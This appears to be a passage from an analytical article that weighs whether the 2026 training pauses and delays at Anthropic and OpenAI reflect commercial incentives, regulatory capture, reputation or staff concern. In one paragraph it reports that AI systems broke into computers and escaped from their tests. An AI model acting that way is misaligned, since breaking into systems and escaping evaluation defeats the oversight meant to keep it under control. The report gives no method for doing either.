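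David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. He raised the usual objection about the fixed costs of regulation, in this case for businesses that build small custom models. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it, but he leaves the exact threshold to regulators.

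UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, gives evidence for and against the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm. A company trying only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. But after a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public and voters are wary of the industry.

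Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown suits AI companies because each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors can see a clearer path to profit if spending slows. If he is right, the companies' requests for a slowdown are weaker evidence that they would sacrifice money for safety.

### Commercial urgency or late precautions

Supporters of market incentives can argue that the incidents made safety urgent for business. Within weeks, and without a new federal law, two rivals had paused valuable work and paid for much more monitoring. Critics can respond that three of the four interruptions in the table came after AI systems had broken into computers or escaped from their tests. They can add that the companies no longer trusted competition to keep them careful.

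Lost customers are the weakest explanation for the pauses. Neither company mentioned losing any when it described its incidents, and investors weren't deterred. Less than four months after disclosing its break-ins, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. Its shares rose 16% on the day it announced the November delay. A broker recommended the shares that day and they joined a major share index, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but investors evidently didn't think it would ruin the company.

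Concern for reputation and fear of the law are both plausible motives. They are hard to tell apart because newspapers and members of Congress began asking questions at almost the same time, and because a company that hopes to influence new laws needs to look responsible. Both motives fit the August pauses well, and they could also explain the November delay, which Anthropic announced 11 days after its listing, together with a request for legislation.

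Staff beliefs probably mattered too. According to reporting described by Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of this reporting. Such beliefs can create commercial pressure, because an AI company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a rival. But that pressure comes from employees, who can see things inside the company that customers can't.

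The critics' reading fits the year better, although Anthropic's work in the spring is a real exception. The November announcements also show roughly how far a company will go alone. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. Amodei has also said the company will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. A long extension while rivals kept training would be much better evidence of conviction than anything either company did in 2026.
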